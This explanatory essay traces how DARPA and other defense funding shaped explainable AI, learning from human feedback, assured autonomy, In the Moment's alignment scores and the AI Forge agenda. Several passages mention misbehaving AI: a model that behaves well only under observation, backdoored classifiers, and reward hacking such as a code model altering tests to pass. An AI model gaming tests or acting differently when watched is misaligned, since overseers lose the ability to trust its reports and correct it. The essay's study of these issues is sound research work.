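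Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment with a medical decision system in which fuller explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance. In another experiment, by James Schaffer of the Army Research Laboratory and colleagues, explanations helped people who didn't know the task well but made those who knew it better too ready to accept the system's advice. That is worrying for the military because its operators are supposed to be experienced.

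People may not need explanations to trust a system the right amount. Since 2014 the Air Force has fitted F-16s with software that takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. At that point the pilot has no time to read an explanation such as a heat map. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues studied why test pilots trusted the software. Important factors included few unnecessary activations, maneuvers like the ones a pilot would choose, and training that demonstrated how reliable it was.

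### Did DARPA create the field?

Alipour and colleagues trace automated explanation back to early medical AI, including systems from the 1970s and 1980s that could list the rules behind their advice. People sometimes credit DARPA instead with creating explainable AI, because papers that used the phrase were rare before 2016 and common a few years later.

The name "explainable artificial intelligence", like the field itself, is older than DARPA's program. In 2004 Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso published "An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior". Because that paper was about a training game for the Army, the military has a better claim to the name than to the field.

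Researchers were also explaining neural networks before DARPA's call. In February 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin released LIME, still one of the best-known methods. It makes many slightly altered versions of an input, records how the system's answers change, and fits a simple model to those answers. DARPA's August slides described the same general approach. The LIME paper's acknowledgments list the Office of Naval Research and a research center that DARPA helped sponsor, so defense money had reached this work before the program existed.

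Other causes also encouraged research on explainable AI. After 2012, deep learning produced models that were much more useful than their predecessors and much harder to understand. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016 and in effect two years later, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Lawyers still argue about how much explanation this requires, but it gave banks and insurers a reason to take an interest in explainable AI.

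Counting papers on "explainable AI" before and after 2016 would treat relabeled work as new, because earlier researchers often wrote about "interpretable" or "transparent" models instead. A better measure would be the share of all machine learning papers that use any of these terms. If that share barely moved while use of "explainable AI" rose sharply, DARPA and others would mostly have changed what people called their work. Comparing European and American papers might also help separate the law's effect from DARPA's.

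DARPA's program certainly spread the term "explainable AI". Mohseni and colleagues, for example, cite Gunning's description of the program when they introduce the term. The program's effect on methods was probably more important. Nourani and colleagues cite a 2018 survey that found 95% of papers in the field evaluated the accuracy of explanation algorithms rather than how people used them. The survey is too early to show whether the program changed this, but it suggests that the program's 12,700 participants were a lot by the field's standards.

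Some of the user testing came from DARPA selecting groups that were already doing it. The Georgia Tech group had released an early version of its study in April 2017, a month before the program's teams started work. But DARPA also required every team to plan for user testing, which a computer vision professor with an ordinary grant could easily have skipped.

Researchers still run such studies. *CoAX* (2026) had 335 people predict an AI system's answers on subjects such as wine quality, with and without explanations. It excluded another 165 who failed a simple comprehension test. If a third of recruits can't follow the explanation after a tutorial, results from the rest will make it look more useful than it would be to the public.

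### From Network Dissection to language models

Network Dissection, an MIT method for finding which concepts a network's units respond to, connects the program to current work on interpretability. Gunning presented it in November 2017 as an example of what the program was doing. But David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had released their paper on the method in April, before the program's teams began, and its acknowledgments don't mention the Explainable AI program. DARPA had taken up research that was already going well. One of Bau's co-authors, Antonio Torralba, was on a team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN.

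The program did help fund the next stage. "GAN Dissection", which Bau, Torralba and colleagues released in 2018, acknowledges both the Explainable AI program and a joint laboratory of MIT and IBM. The paper applied the approach to networks that generate pictures. The researchers found units associated with trees, switched them off, and saw trees disappear from the generated scenes. This is stronger evidence than a match between a unit and a concept, because it shows that the units helped produce the trees.

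In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues did something similar with language in "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT". They traced where a language model stores facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and then edited them. In the paper they thanked the Explainable AI program, a second DARPA program and Open Philanthropy, which had given them a grant for AI alignment. They also thanked Bill Ferguson, who led the Raytheon BBN team.

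Bau now runs a laboratory at Northeastern University. In 2024 the NSF awarded $9 million to a project he leads, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets academics examine the insides of large models that they couldn't afford to run themselves.

Bau's main question, about what the parts of a network represent and do, stayed much the same while his funders changed. This suggests that DARPA chose to fund work he already wanted to do rather than changing what he studied. Its support probably helped him work faster, and it may have mattered that the money lasted long enough for him to move from images to language. But he also had money from companies and civilian agencies, and his research did not need analysts or drone operators as its users.

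### Explanations for users and studies of mechanisms

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes DARPA's explainable AI program as focused largely on explanations that justify individual decisions after the model has made them. Such explanations are meant to help an operator decide whether to rely on the system while using it. For example, if a truck detector flags a vehicle, the operator might see the wheels highlighted and a few similar pictures, which let her check that the detector isn't reacting to a shadow.

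Such an explanation doesn't establish what is happening inside the model. The highlighted wheels might be only part of the reason, and they might not reveal a backdoor. Charles River's team generated explanations from a separate causal model fitted to the agent's behavior, so an explanation could be sensible and still misdescribe the agent's calculations. This matters more to a safety researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only under observation, because she would expect such a model to yield a plausible account of its good behavior.

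A researcher studying mechanisms would look for the parts of the network that detect wheels, disable them, and see whether the detector still works. She might discover that it also relies on desert sand. But her findings may take months and fill a technical paper, and an operator with 30 seconds couldn't tell from them whether to accept the next alert. They also don't show whether the operator would understand a warning about sand, or remember it at the end of a long shift.

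The two approaches can help each other. Turek reports that Carnegie Mellon researchers built a tool to help people find backdoors in classifiers from the TrojAI program. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. For the tool to work, its pictures had to be understandable to the person and reveal something true about the model.

Sometimes an agent's behavior has very little reasoning behind it. Before it turned to StarCraft, Charles River's team trained an agent to play Amidar, a 1980s arcade game. The agent seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment, and Druce and colleagues wanted to tell users that it had turned to avoid an enemy. They only thought to check this because their software kept producing explanations that made no sense. When they removed enemies from the game, or marked parts of the board as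 already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations.

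## What did defense programs do to research on reinforcement learning?

Defense agencies paid for some of the early research on agents that learn what people want, because they needed robots that people could teach without programming. Researchers at Berkeley turned part of this work into a proposal for alignment, and companies later did most of the work applying human feedback to language models. DARPA's programs moved on to learning systems in vehicles and aircraft, where safety usually means staying within physical limits.

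In reinforcement learning, someone has to write the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's actions. Writing one is easy for chess but hard for almost anything a soldier or a driver does.

### Learning from a driver's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behavior. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used a version of it on Crusher, an off-road vehicle built for DARPA. The goal of the agency's program was for a robot to cross rough country safely and as fast as possible between waypoints up to 2 km apart, according to *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010).

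Crusher's planner chose the route with the lowest total penalty, so engineers had to assign a penalty to every kind of terrain and decide, for instance, how much dense vegetation the vehicle should drive through to avoid a small ditch. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, point out that people are good at driving off-road but bad at explaining their preferences. The researchers therefore had people demonstrate good driving and used an algorithm to infer the penalties from the demonstrations.

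Suppose the vehicle can reach its goal by going straight through two squares of bushes and two of grass, or around through six squares of grass. If every square costs 1, the planner goes straight, at a cost of 4. The human driver goes around. The algorithm compares the two routes and finds that the planner's has two more squares of bushes and four fewer of grass. If it adjusts costs by 0.2 per square of difference, bushes go up to 1.4 and grass goes down to 0.2. The straight route now costs 3.2 and the detour 1.2, so the planner takes the detour too.

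Many other costs would explain the same choice. The detour is cheaper whenever a square of bushes costs more than twice as much as a square of grass, and one demonstration can't narrow it down further. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this ambiguity by giving every possible route a probability:

P(route) = e^(reward of that route) / sum of e^(reward) over all possible routes

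The model treats better routes as more likely and equally good routes as equally likely, and it can handle drivers who sometimes make mistakes. The researchers tested it on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predicted routes matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72% for a model that assumed they took the fastest route. The paper names no funder, so we can't tell from it whether defense money supported the work.

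The Crusher paper lists funding from DARPA, through a contract on unmanned ground vehicles, and from the Army Research Laboratory, through one of its collaborative alliances. The method saved a lot of labor. Over more than three years, engineers had made 145 changes to the structure of the hand-built cost function for Crusher's onboard sensors and over 300 changes to its parameters. The learned cost function needed about 3 km of demonstration driving, which took a few hours.

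Learning the function did not make the vehicle safer. Silver and colleagues compared the hand-built function with three learned ones over more than 150 km. Safety operators made an emergency stop on about 2.7 of every 100 stretches with the hand-built function and 5.4 with one of the learned ones. The vehicle drove slightly faster with the best learned function than with the hand-built one, and the difference between their stop rates, 3.0 and 2.7, was not statistically significant.

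The method also works whatever the driver's goal. *Solving Real Problems on a Real System* describes a planner that looked for paths through thick vegetation after being trained on "stealthy" driving.

### Training an agent with approval

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate but easy to judge. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system for such tasks from the University of Texas at Austin. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict these responses and picks the action it expects the trainer to like most.

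For example, an agent playing Tetris might predict approval of 0.5 for a placement that leaves a gap and 0.3 for one that lies flat. It leaves the gap, and the trainer presses "disapprove", which counts as −1, so the prediction was 1.5 too high. If the agent corrects a fifth of each error, its estimate for leaving a gap falls to 0.2, and next time it will lay the piece flat.

A TAMER agent chooses the move it expects its trainer to approve of and relies on the trainer to think ahead, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up rewards over the whole game. This makes learning much faster. When nine people trained agents to play Tetris, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines by the third game. Some other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but had learned nothing after 500 games.

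Knox and Stone thank the NSF for a fellowship and DARPA for support from its Bootstrapped Learning program. That program aimed to develop machines that people could teach in the field, much as they would teach a student, without writing code. TAMER fits this aim well, and at least a quarter of the trainers in the experiments did not know how to code. But the aim is hardly military, since a company selling household robots would want the same thing.

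The Army became more directly involved in the next version. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) had four authors, three of whom worked at the Army Research Laboratory. It added a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images, and tested the agent on an Atari bowling game that the leading algorithms of the time had failed to master. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. All nine agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better.

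The paper lists the NSF, Intel, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin as funders of the Texas laboratory. Its acknowledgments mention no Army grants, although the Army was paying most of the authors' salaries. According to Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning*, the purpose of the research was to let operators correct robots in real time. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, Bowling, which is far from that use.

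### How the idea became an alignment proposal

Alignment researchers had a different use for inverse reinforcement learning. If a robot could learn what people want by watching them, nobody would have to write down the right goal in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the danger of a wrong goal with an example from a standard textbook, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

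"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two problems with having a robot learn what people want only by watching them. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than she would by slowing down and showing it where she keeps the spare beans. The robot would also learn more if it asked questions.

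"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats value alignment as a game between a human and a robot who share one reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ, a number from 0 to 1, and a staple at 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that assumes people always act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5 and guesses 0.25, the middle of that range. It then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 on her turn. The robot concludes that she likes both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gains 4.1 on the robot's turn after losing 0.02 on her own.

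| Her move | Value of her items | Robot's response | Value of robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The best way to act in front of a learner can differ from the best way to act alone, but standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes they are the same. In the cooperative game, teaching and learning follow from the shared reward, so no one has to program them in. The robot also stays uncertain about the goal, which gives it a reason to accept correction.

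The proposal has large gaps. It assumes that the human knows her own reward function and that the two players can coordinate on a strategy beforehand, though such coordination is infeasible in practice, according to the paper. The mathematics is also hard to scale. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but its method could still solve only small problems.

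Some of the same researchers developed inverse reward design, which treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence of what she wants, not a complete statement of it. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that this method reduced reward hacking in experiments. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the university's self-driving car center, as well as the DARPA program on scientific discovery, the Future of Life Institute and the NSF. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had been working on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. DARPA's money helped people pursue an idea they already had, and nothing in the paper resembles a military task. DARPA seems to have selected an existing line of research, and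 to have done so fairly accidentally.

### Why companies developed preference learning

The method that made human feedback central to modern AI came from companies. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in June 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* describes a training loop in which people choose between two short clips of an agent's behavior, a model learns to predict their choices, and that model supplies the agent's reward.

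The calculation has the same form as the formula for taxi routes, with only two options. If the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Statisticians had used the same model of paired comparisons since the 1950s, so the similarity doesn't show that the idea came from defense-funded robotics.

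Christiano's team cited TAMER but traced their basic approach to work by researchers in France. They thought that learning only while a person watches would be infeasible for Atari games. Three months later, Warnell and colleagues did it for one Atari game. They preferred their method because it needed only a few thousand steps and a laptop, while Christiano's needed around 10 million steps in a simulator. This difference matters much more for a robot in a field with no simulator than for a company that owns data centers.

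OpenAI applied preference learning to language models in 2019 and used it to train models to follow instructions in 2022. Other companies did similar work. These companies had large models, paid raters and products that needed to behave well in conversation. Defense agencies helped support related research, but there is little sign that they contributed much to the method chatbots now use.

### Assured Autonomy and the limits of proof

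DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, announced in 2017, paid teams to prove, before use, limits on how neural networks would behave, to monitor them during use, and to update the safety argument as evidence came in. Engineers usually certify an aircraft's software by showing that it meets its requirements, and then don't change it. But a neural network has no readable rules to check, and it may change if it keeps learning.

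A vehicle traveling at 20 meters per second that can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 meters, to stop. Engineers can let a neural network drive and add a simple monitoring program that takes over and brakes when an obstacle is 45 meters away. They need to verify only that program and the brakes. But the guarantee fails if the camera measures 60 meters when the true distance is 30.

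Boeing supplied the program with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of the runway. In 2020 Daniel Fremont, Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, including researchers at Boeing, reported testing whether the network kept the aircraft close to the centerline in a flight simulator. Their software automatically searched for conditions that made the network fail, varying the time of day and the clouds, among other things, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network on these cases fixed several of the failures, but not all.

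Proving that a learned system was safe turned out to be much harder than testing it. Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, also supported by DARPA, used reinforcement learning to train a small racing car that steers by laser measurements. In 2020 they found that the best verification tools could handle about 40 laser beams, while a real sensor has around a thousand. When they drove the real car, the proofs were a good guide to its safety in places that resembled the mathematical model, but the laser sometimes produced faulty readings that the model left out.

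DARPA followed this with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a program to combine neural networks with explicit rules that are easier to verify. DARPA planned for it to last about four years from 2023, so it should still be running in 2026. Another program, TIAMAT, began in 2024 and funds research on transferring what an agent learned in a rough simulation to the real world.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

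Also in 2017, DARPA started a program to build systems that keep learning after they are deployed. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A drone that scores 90 at landing on grass may score only 60 after it has trained on sand.

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins helped develop common measures for the program. These measures cover how well a system keeps old skills, whether old skills help with new ones and vice versa, how the system compares with a system trained on only one task, and how quickly it learns. In the drone example, the 30-point loss would count against the system even if it had become excellent at landing on sand. Five groups of teams used the measures on different problems, including simulated driving, drones, household robots and StarCraft.

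DARPA's plan for Lifelong Learning Machines included safety and monitoring, but these measures all concern performance. The program also worsened the problem behind Assured Autonomy, because a drone that keeps learning changes after engineers have tested it. It might land as well as before but learn to fly closer to people.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, announced in 2019, used dogfights to study whether pilots would trust AI to fly for them. The idea was that pilots might one day leave close maneuvering to the aircraft and concentrate on directing a larger battle. University of Iowa researchers fitted a jet trainer with sensors that recorded pilots' physical reactions, because pilots who say they trust the software may still keep checking on it.

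In August 2020 the agency held the AlphaDogfight contest, in which AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s. Most of the teams were companies, though one came from Georgia Tech's research institute. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The contest favored the machine in some ways. The agents knew exactly where their opponent was, which real sensors can't guarantee, and both sides had only guns. Heron's agent often won by flying straight at the pilot and shooting very accurately. Air Force training rules forbid such head-on gun attacks because the planes could collide. An agent trained in a simulator learns to avoid crashes only if its reward penalizes them enough, so this was a small example of a reward that left out something people care about.

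From December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Over 21 test flights, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say who won, so the public results show whether the agent could fly safely but not how well it fought.

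DARPA's next program in this area, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, was under way in 2025. It covers battles between several aircraft beyond visual range, where neither side can see everything the other is doing.

### What vehicles and aircraft favored

Some kinds of safety research are much easier with vehicles and aircraft, because an engineer can write a rule like "stay within this distance of the centerline" as a formula, measure whether the system follows it, and sometimes prove that it will. Nobody has a comparable formula for "don't flatter the user". Military systems also have operators, which explains why so much of this work studies how people supervise machines. For example, DARPA's swarm program, OFFSET, looked for ways to let a small team direct up to 250 drones and ground robots in a city.

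These choices probably steered some university work, though at Berkeley the DARPA funding seems to have changed the test case more than the research question. Berkeley's researchers already had their testing software and money from the NSF and car companies, so they would very likely have tested some autonomous vehicle anyway. But without the DARPA program, they might not have had Boeing's aircraft network to test.

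Research on reward hacking in language models developed mostly outside defense programs. The companies training these models encountered reward hacking in their own products and had the access needed to study it. For example, a model trained to write code that passes a set of tests may learn to alter the tests, and limits on speed or distance would not catch that. Defense programs did some work on human values, such as DARPA's In the Moment program, which tries to match AI decisions to those of trusted people.

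Knox and Stone came close to this problem in 2009, when they listed as future work the tasks in which a trainer can't judge the agent promptly because its behavior is sometimes hidden or the results come later. Someone training a Tetris agent can see the whole board, but someone rating 10,000 lines of code written by a language model can't see everything the model did, and may approve a program that only looks correct.

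## What do safety and alignment mean in defense research programs?

In most defense programs, an aligned AI system is one that does what its operator or commander wants, and a safe one does so reliably. Many civilian researchers would accept both definitions as a starting point. But these definitions leave out people the system could hurt who have no say over it, such as a wounded prisoner or a family living near a target.

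Three questions help compare programs: whose intent counts, who might be harmed, and what evidence would be enough to trust the system. The answers are unusually precise for DARPA's In the Moment program because its researchers had to quantify alignment.

### How In the Moment measures alignment

DARPA launched In the Moment in 2022 to find a basis for trusting AI systems with decisions that have no right answer to test them against. For example, experienced medics may disagree about which of two bleeding soldiers to treat first. In its solicitation, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could make such decisions "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving or supervising each one, and excluded methods that still needed a person to make the difficult decisions. DARPA nevertheless classed the program as basic research.

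DARPA imagined that soldiers with little medical training might rely on software modeled on a group of expert medics. It also imagined that the commander of a combat hospital might have software tuned to her own judgment, because she would have to answer for its decisions.

The central idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about exactly where a tumor ends, so researchers compare the outline drawn by software with the range of outlines that radiologists draw. If it falls within that range, they consider the software comparable to a human expert. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), program manager Matt Turek proposed judging software's decisions the same way, by comparing them with the range of decisions that human experts make.

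Researchers start by choosing attributes, traits that influence someone's decisions, such as a reluctance to take risks. They ask a few medics whom the military already trusts (DARPA expected three to five) to make a series of difficult choices, and use the answers to rate each medic on every attribute. The algorithm then answers the same questions. An alignment score, normally from 0 to 1, measures how closely the algorithm matches the group or one particular medic.

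DARPA left the formula for the score to the research teams. A simple one would subtract the average gap between the medic's and the algorithm's values from 1. If a medic is at 0.8 for avoiding risk and 0.3 for sticking to protocol, and the algorithm is at 0.6 and 0.3, the average gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

The main test was whether people would delegate decisions to the algorithm. Triage professionals would read sets of decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, an ordinary one or a person, and then choose which decision-maker they would trust. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the ordinary one 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second. Under these measures, which do not include patient outcomes, alignment means matching the intent of trusted experts, and the evidence for it is that other experts would delegate to the algorithm.

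### Setting a language model to be fair or unfair

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), researchers at three companies, tried this with language models in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They used 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. Each scenario offers choices that reflect a high or low level of one of six attributes.

| Attribute | What someone high in it does | Scenarios |
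|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when that seems to waste time | 3 |
| Fairness | Treats people the same whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Accepts a somewhat worse average result to make the outcome more certain | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favors patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
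| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from some | 21 |

The researchers asked a model to make a decision five times as someone high in an attribute and five times as someone low in it. If the target was high fairness, an option gained a vote each time the model chose it as a high-fairness person and lost a vote each time the model chose it as a low-fairness person. For example, if the model chose to treat a stranger before a friend in four of the five high-fairness answers and one of the five low-fairness answers, that option would score 4 − 1 = 3. Treating the friend first would score 1 − 4 = −3, so the model would treat the stranger first.

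The best model, a version of Llama 2, matched the target 83% of the time when the target was high and 86% when it was low. Without instructions about the attribute, it averaged 50%. Another model, Falcon 7B, did no better than guessing even with the full method. The link between each choice and its attribute was meant to be obvious to a person, so an error rate of about 15% is fairly high. But these models are from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better.

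"Aligned" has an unusual meaning here, because a model that favors its friends counts as correct when the target is low fairness. The score measures how well someone can set the model to a chosen point on the scale, whether that point is good or bad.

### What the medics preferred

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report later results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The study used four attributes: whether someone favors patients who were not to blame, whether she favors her own unit, how much she protects herself, and whether she stays with current patients or searches for more.

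The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed her decisions from AI systems set to resemble or differ from her. When participants had to choose between an aligned system and an ordinary one, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which was DARPA's target for the second phase.

But alignment correlated only weakly with how much participants trusted a system (0.22 and 0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because someone who finds the aligned system only slightly better will still pick it whenever she has to choose.

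Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial with medics at two military sites in October 2025. The medics learned only afterward that they had been judging an AI system, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which gives no results. These trials concern medics' trust, so they can't show whether more patients would survive.

In the Moment has also funded a good deal of academic work. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports 60 related publications by the company and its university partners, many of them on pluralistic alignment, the problem of aligning AI with people whose values differ. Civilian researchers face the same problem, and *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA funded through the program, is not about combat.

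### A faithful system that harms someone else

*ALIGN* (2025) presents software for comparing such systems. In one example, a medic has to decide who to treat first, a thief or someone who is less badly hurt. An ordinary language model chooses the thief because the thief's injuries are more serious. When the researchers set the model to value moral desert highly, it chooses the other person.

In Kitware's later method, a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. Suppose the target is a medic who scores 0.9 for moral desert, and the model rates treating the other patient first at 0.8 and treating the thief first at 0.1. Those ratings are 0.1 and 0.8 away from the target, so the formula picks treating the other patient first.

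Suppose the thief will bleed to death in ten minutes, while the other patient has a broken wrist that could wait an hour. The algorithm treats the wrist first, and the thief dies. By the program's measures, nothing has gone wrong, because the algorithm made the choice the medic would have made, and she would probably delegate to it again. A more reliable algorithm would make this choice every time.

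The same could happen with a medic who favors her own unit, and the person left waiting might be a wounded enemy. The First Geneva Convention allows some wounded soldiers to be treated before others only for urgent medical reasons, so an algorithm that copied this medic exactly could break the law.

Researchers can measure a bias without endorsing it. Dstl's question about favoring one's own side, for example, compared patients with similar injuries. A hospital could use the scores to identify a medic who puts blame ahead of medical need, and refuse to have an algorithm copy her. DARPA hired a separate team to work on policy and ethics, led by a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to DARPA (2023). The solicitation asked this part of the program to help draft a way of certifying such algorithms. A rule that the most urgent patient comes first,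 whatever the medic prefers, would have saved the thief, but it would have to come from outside the alignment score.

Responsibility is harder to settle. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that when a relative dies, many people want to know that whoever was responsible feels regret or did their best. DARPA's hospital commander would be formally responsible, but she might never have seen the case.

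### The 2020 principles and ASIMOV

The DoD adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, on the advice of a panel of outside experts. AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under these principles, people stay responsible for what a system does, the department tries to minimize unintended bias, and staff understand the system well enough to audit it. Officials also have to define each system's uses and test it for them throughout its life, and operators need a way to switch it off if it starts doing things they did not intend.

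The principles protect more people than In the Moment's score does, because bias and unintended consequences can harm anyone. But they mainly address harm the department did not intend. If an operator uses a system to hurt someone on purpose, and it works as designed, the laws of war determine whether she was allowed to.

DARPA tried to make such judgments measurable with ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which it announced in 2024. The seven teams it chose were mostly companies, including Lockheed Martin and Kitware, though the University of New South Wales in Australia led one. Their job was to develop benchmarks, rather than weapons, for measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

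For example, a drone might have orders to strike a truck on an empty road. The decision gets harder if people are walking beside the truck, and harder still if the camera can't show whether they are carrying rifles or farm tools. A benchmark could vary these details one at a time and record when the drone requests help, holds fire or attacks.

ASIMOV takes civilians into account in a way that In the Moment's alignment score does not. Its standard is still a military one, made up of the commander's intent, the rules of engagement and the law. A pacifist and a general could agree that a drone scored 0.9 on such a benchmark and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Officials might also mistake a score for ethical readiness for permission to use the system.

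### What the 2026 strategy changed

The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 prioritized speed, though it did not repeal the 2020 principles. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He dismissed earlier ideas about "responsible AI" as utopian and ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services.

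The contract language changes whose intent a model is supposed to follow. A company might train its model to refuse certain requests, such as help with choosing targets, or forbid such uses in its terms. Under the new strategy, the department wants models without these restrictions, so that only the law limits how its staff can use them. If a model refused a lawful order because its developer thought the order was wrong, the developer would consider the model well aligned, while the department would consider it defective.

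The AI developer Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by labeling the company a supply chain risk. The strategy covers what the department buys and uses, and it places no such condition on university grants. But it affects what military users will want from the research, and fewer program managers may be interested in a professor's work on models that refuse unethical orders.

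### Where AI Forge came from

In the same month, DARPA held a workshop that took alignment problems much more seriously. The agency was preparing AI Forge, a program for university research on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for such a program in July 2025. DARPA runs it with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

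At the workshop, eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on a list of research challenges. DARPA's description of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities are supposed to do the research. The agency published the list on June 1, 2026, and gave universities three weeks to say what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses.

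DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says the program exists because companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff. A chatbot company can accept an occasional strange answer that a military unit could not. On its program page, DARPA offers participating companies more credibility on national security and a chance to help shape how the government verifies AI systems.

The NSF's involvement is notable because it is a civilian agency. NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said the program would advance AI capabilities for the benefit of national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". A professor who has always avoided military grants could now find that military and intelligence officials helped choose the problems for an NSF-backed program in her field.

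### The 15 challenges

The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, has five challenges in each area. DARPA plans to revise it every six months.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior | Build models that know when they are unsure and ask for help | Resist poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over long interactions, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of a system came from | Defend against attackers that adapt |
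| Automate explanations and check that they are true | Limit what an AI agent can do | Protect groups of agents when some are compromised |
| Explain an agent's plans and actions | Correct an agent while it is running | Secure systems that keep learning |
| Evaluate AI scientists that surpass human experts | Design tests that predict performance in real use | Agree on credible measures of robustness |

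DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". Safety researchers usually use the term for measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned and trying to get around them. DARPA's definition is closer to what many of these researchers would call alignment, though the challenge on limiting agents starts from the assumption that an agent may not be trustworthy.

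The "human" in DARPA's definition is usually an operator. The challenge on uncertainty, for instance, requires evidence that a model will adhere to "operator intent". The agenda mentions privacy and the harm that a rogue AI scientist might do, but it doesn't discuss civilians in a war zone or the laws of war. A system that carried out an unlawful order perfectly could still meet the definition of control.

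### What AI Forge takes from alignment research

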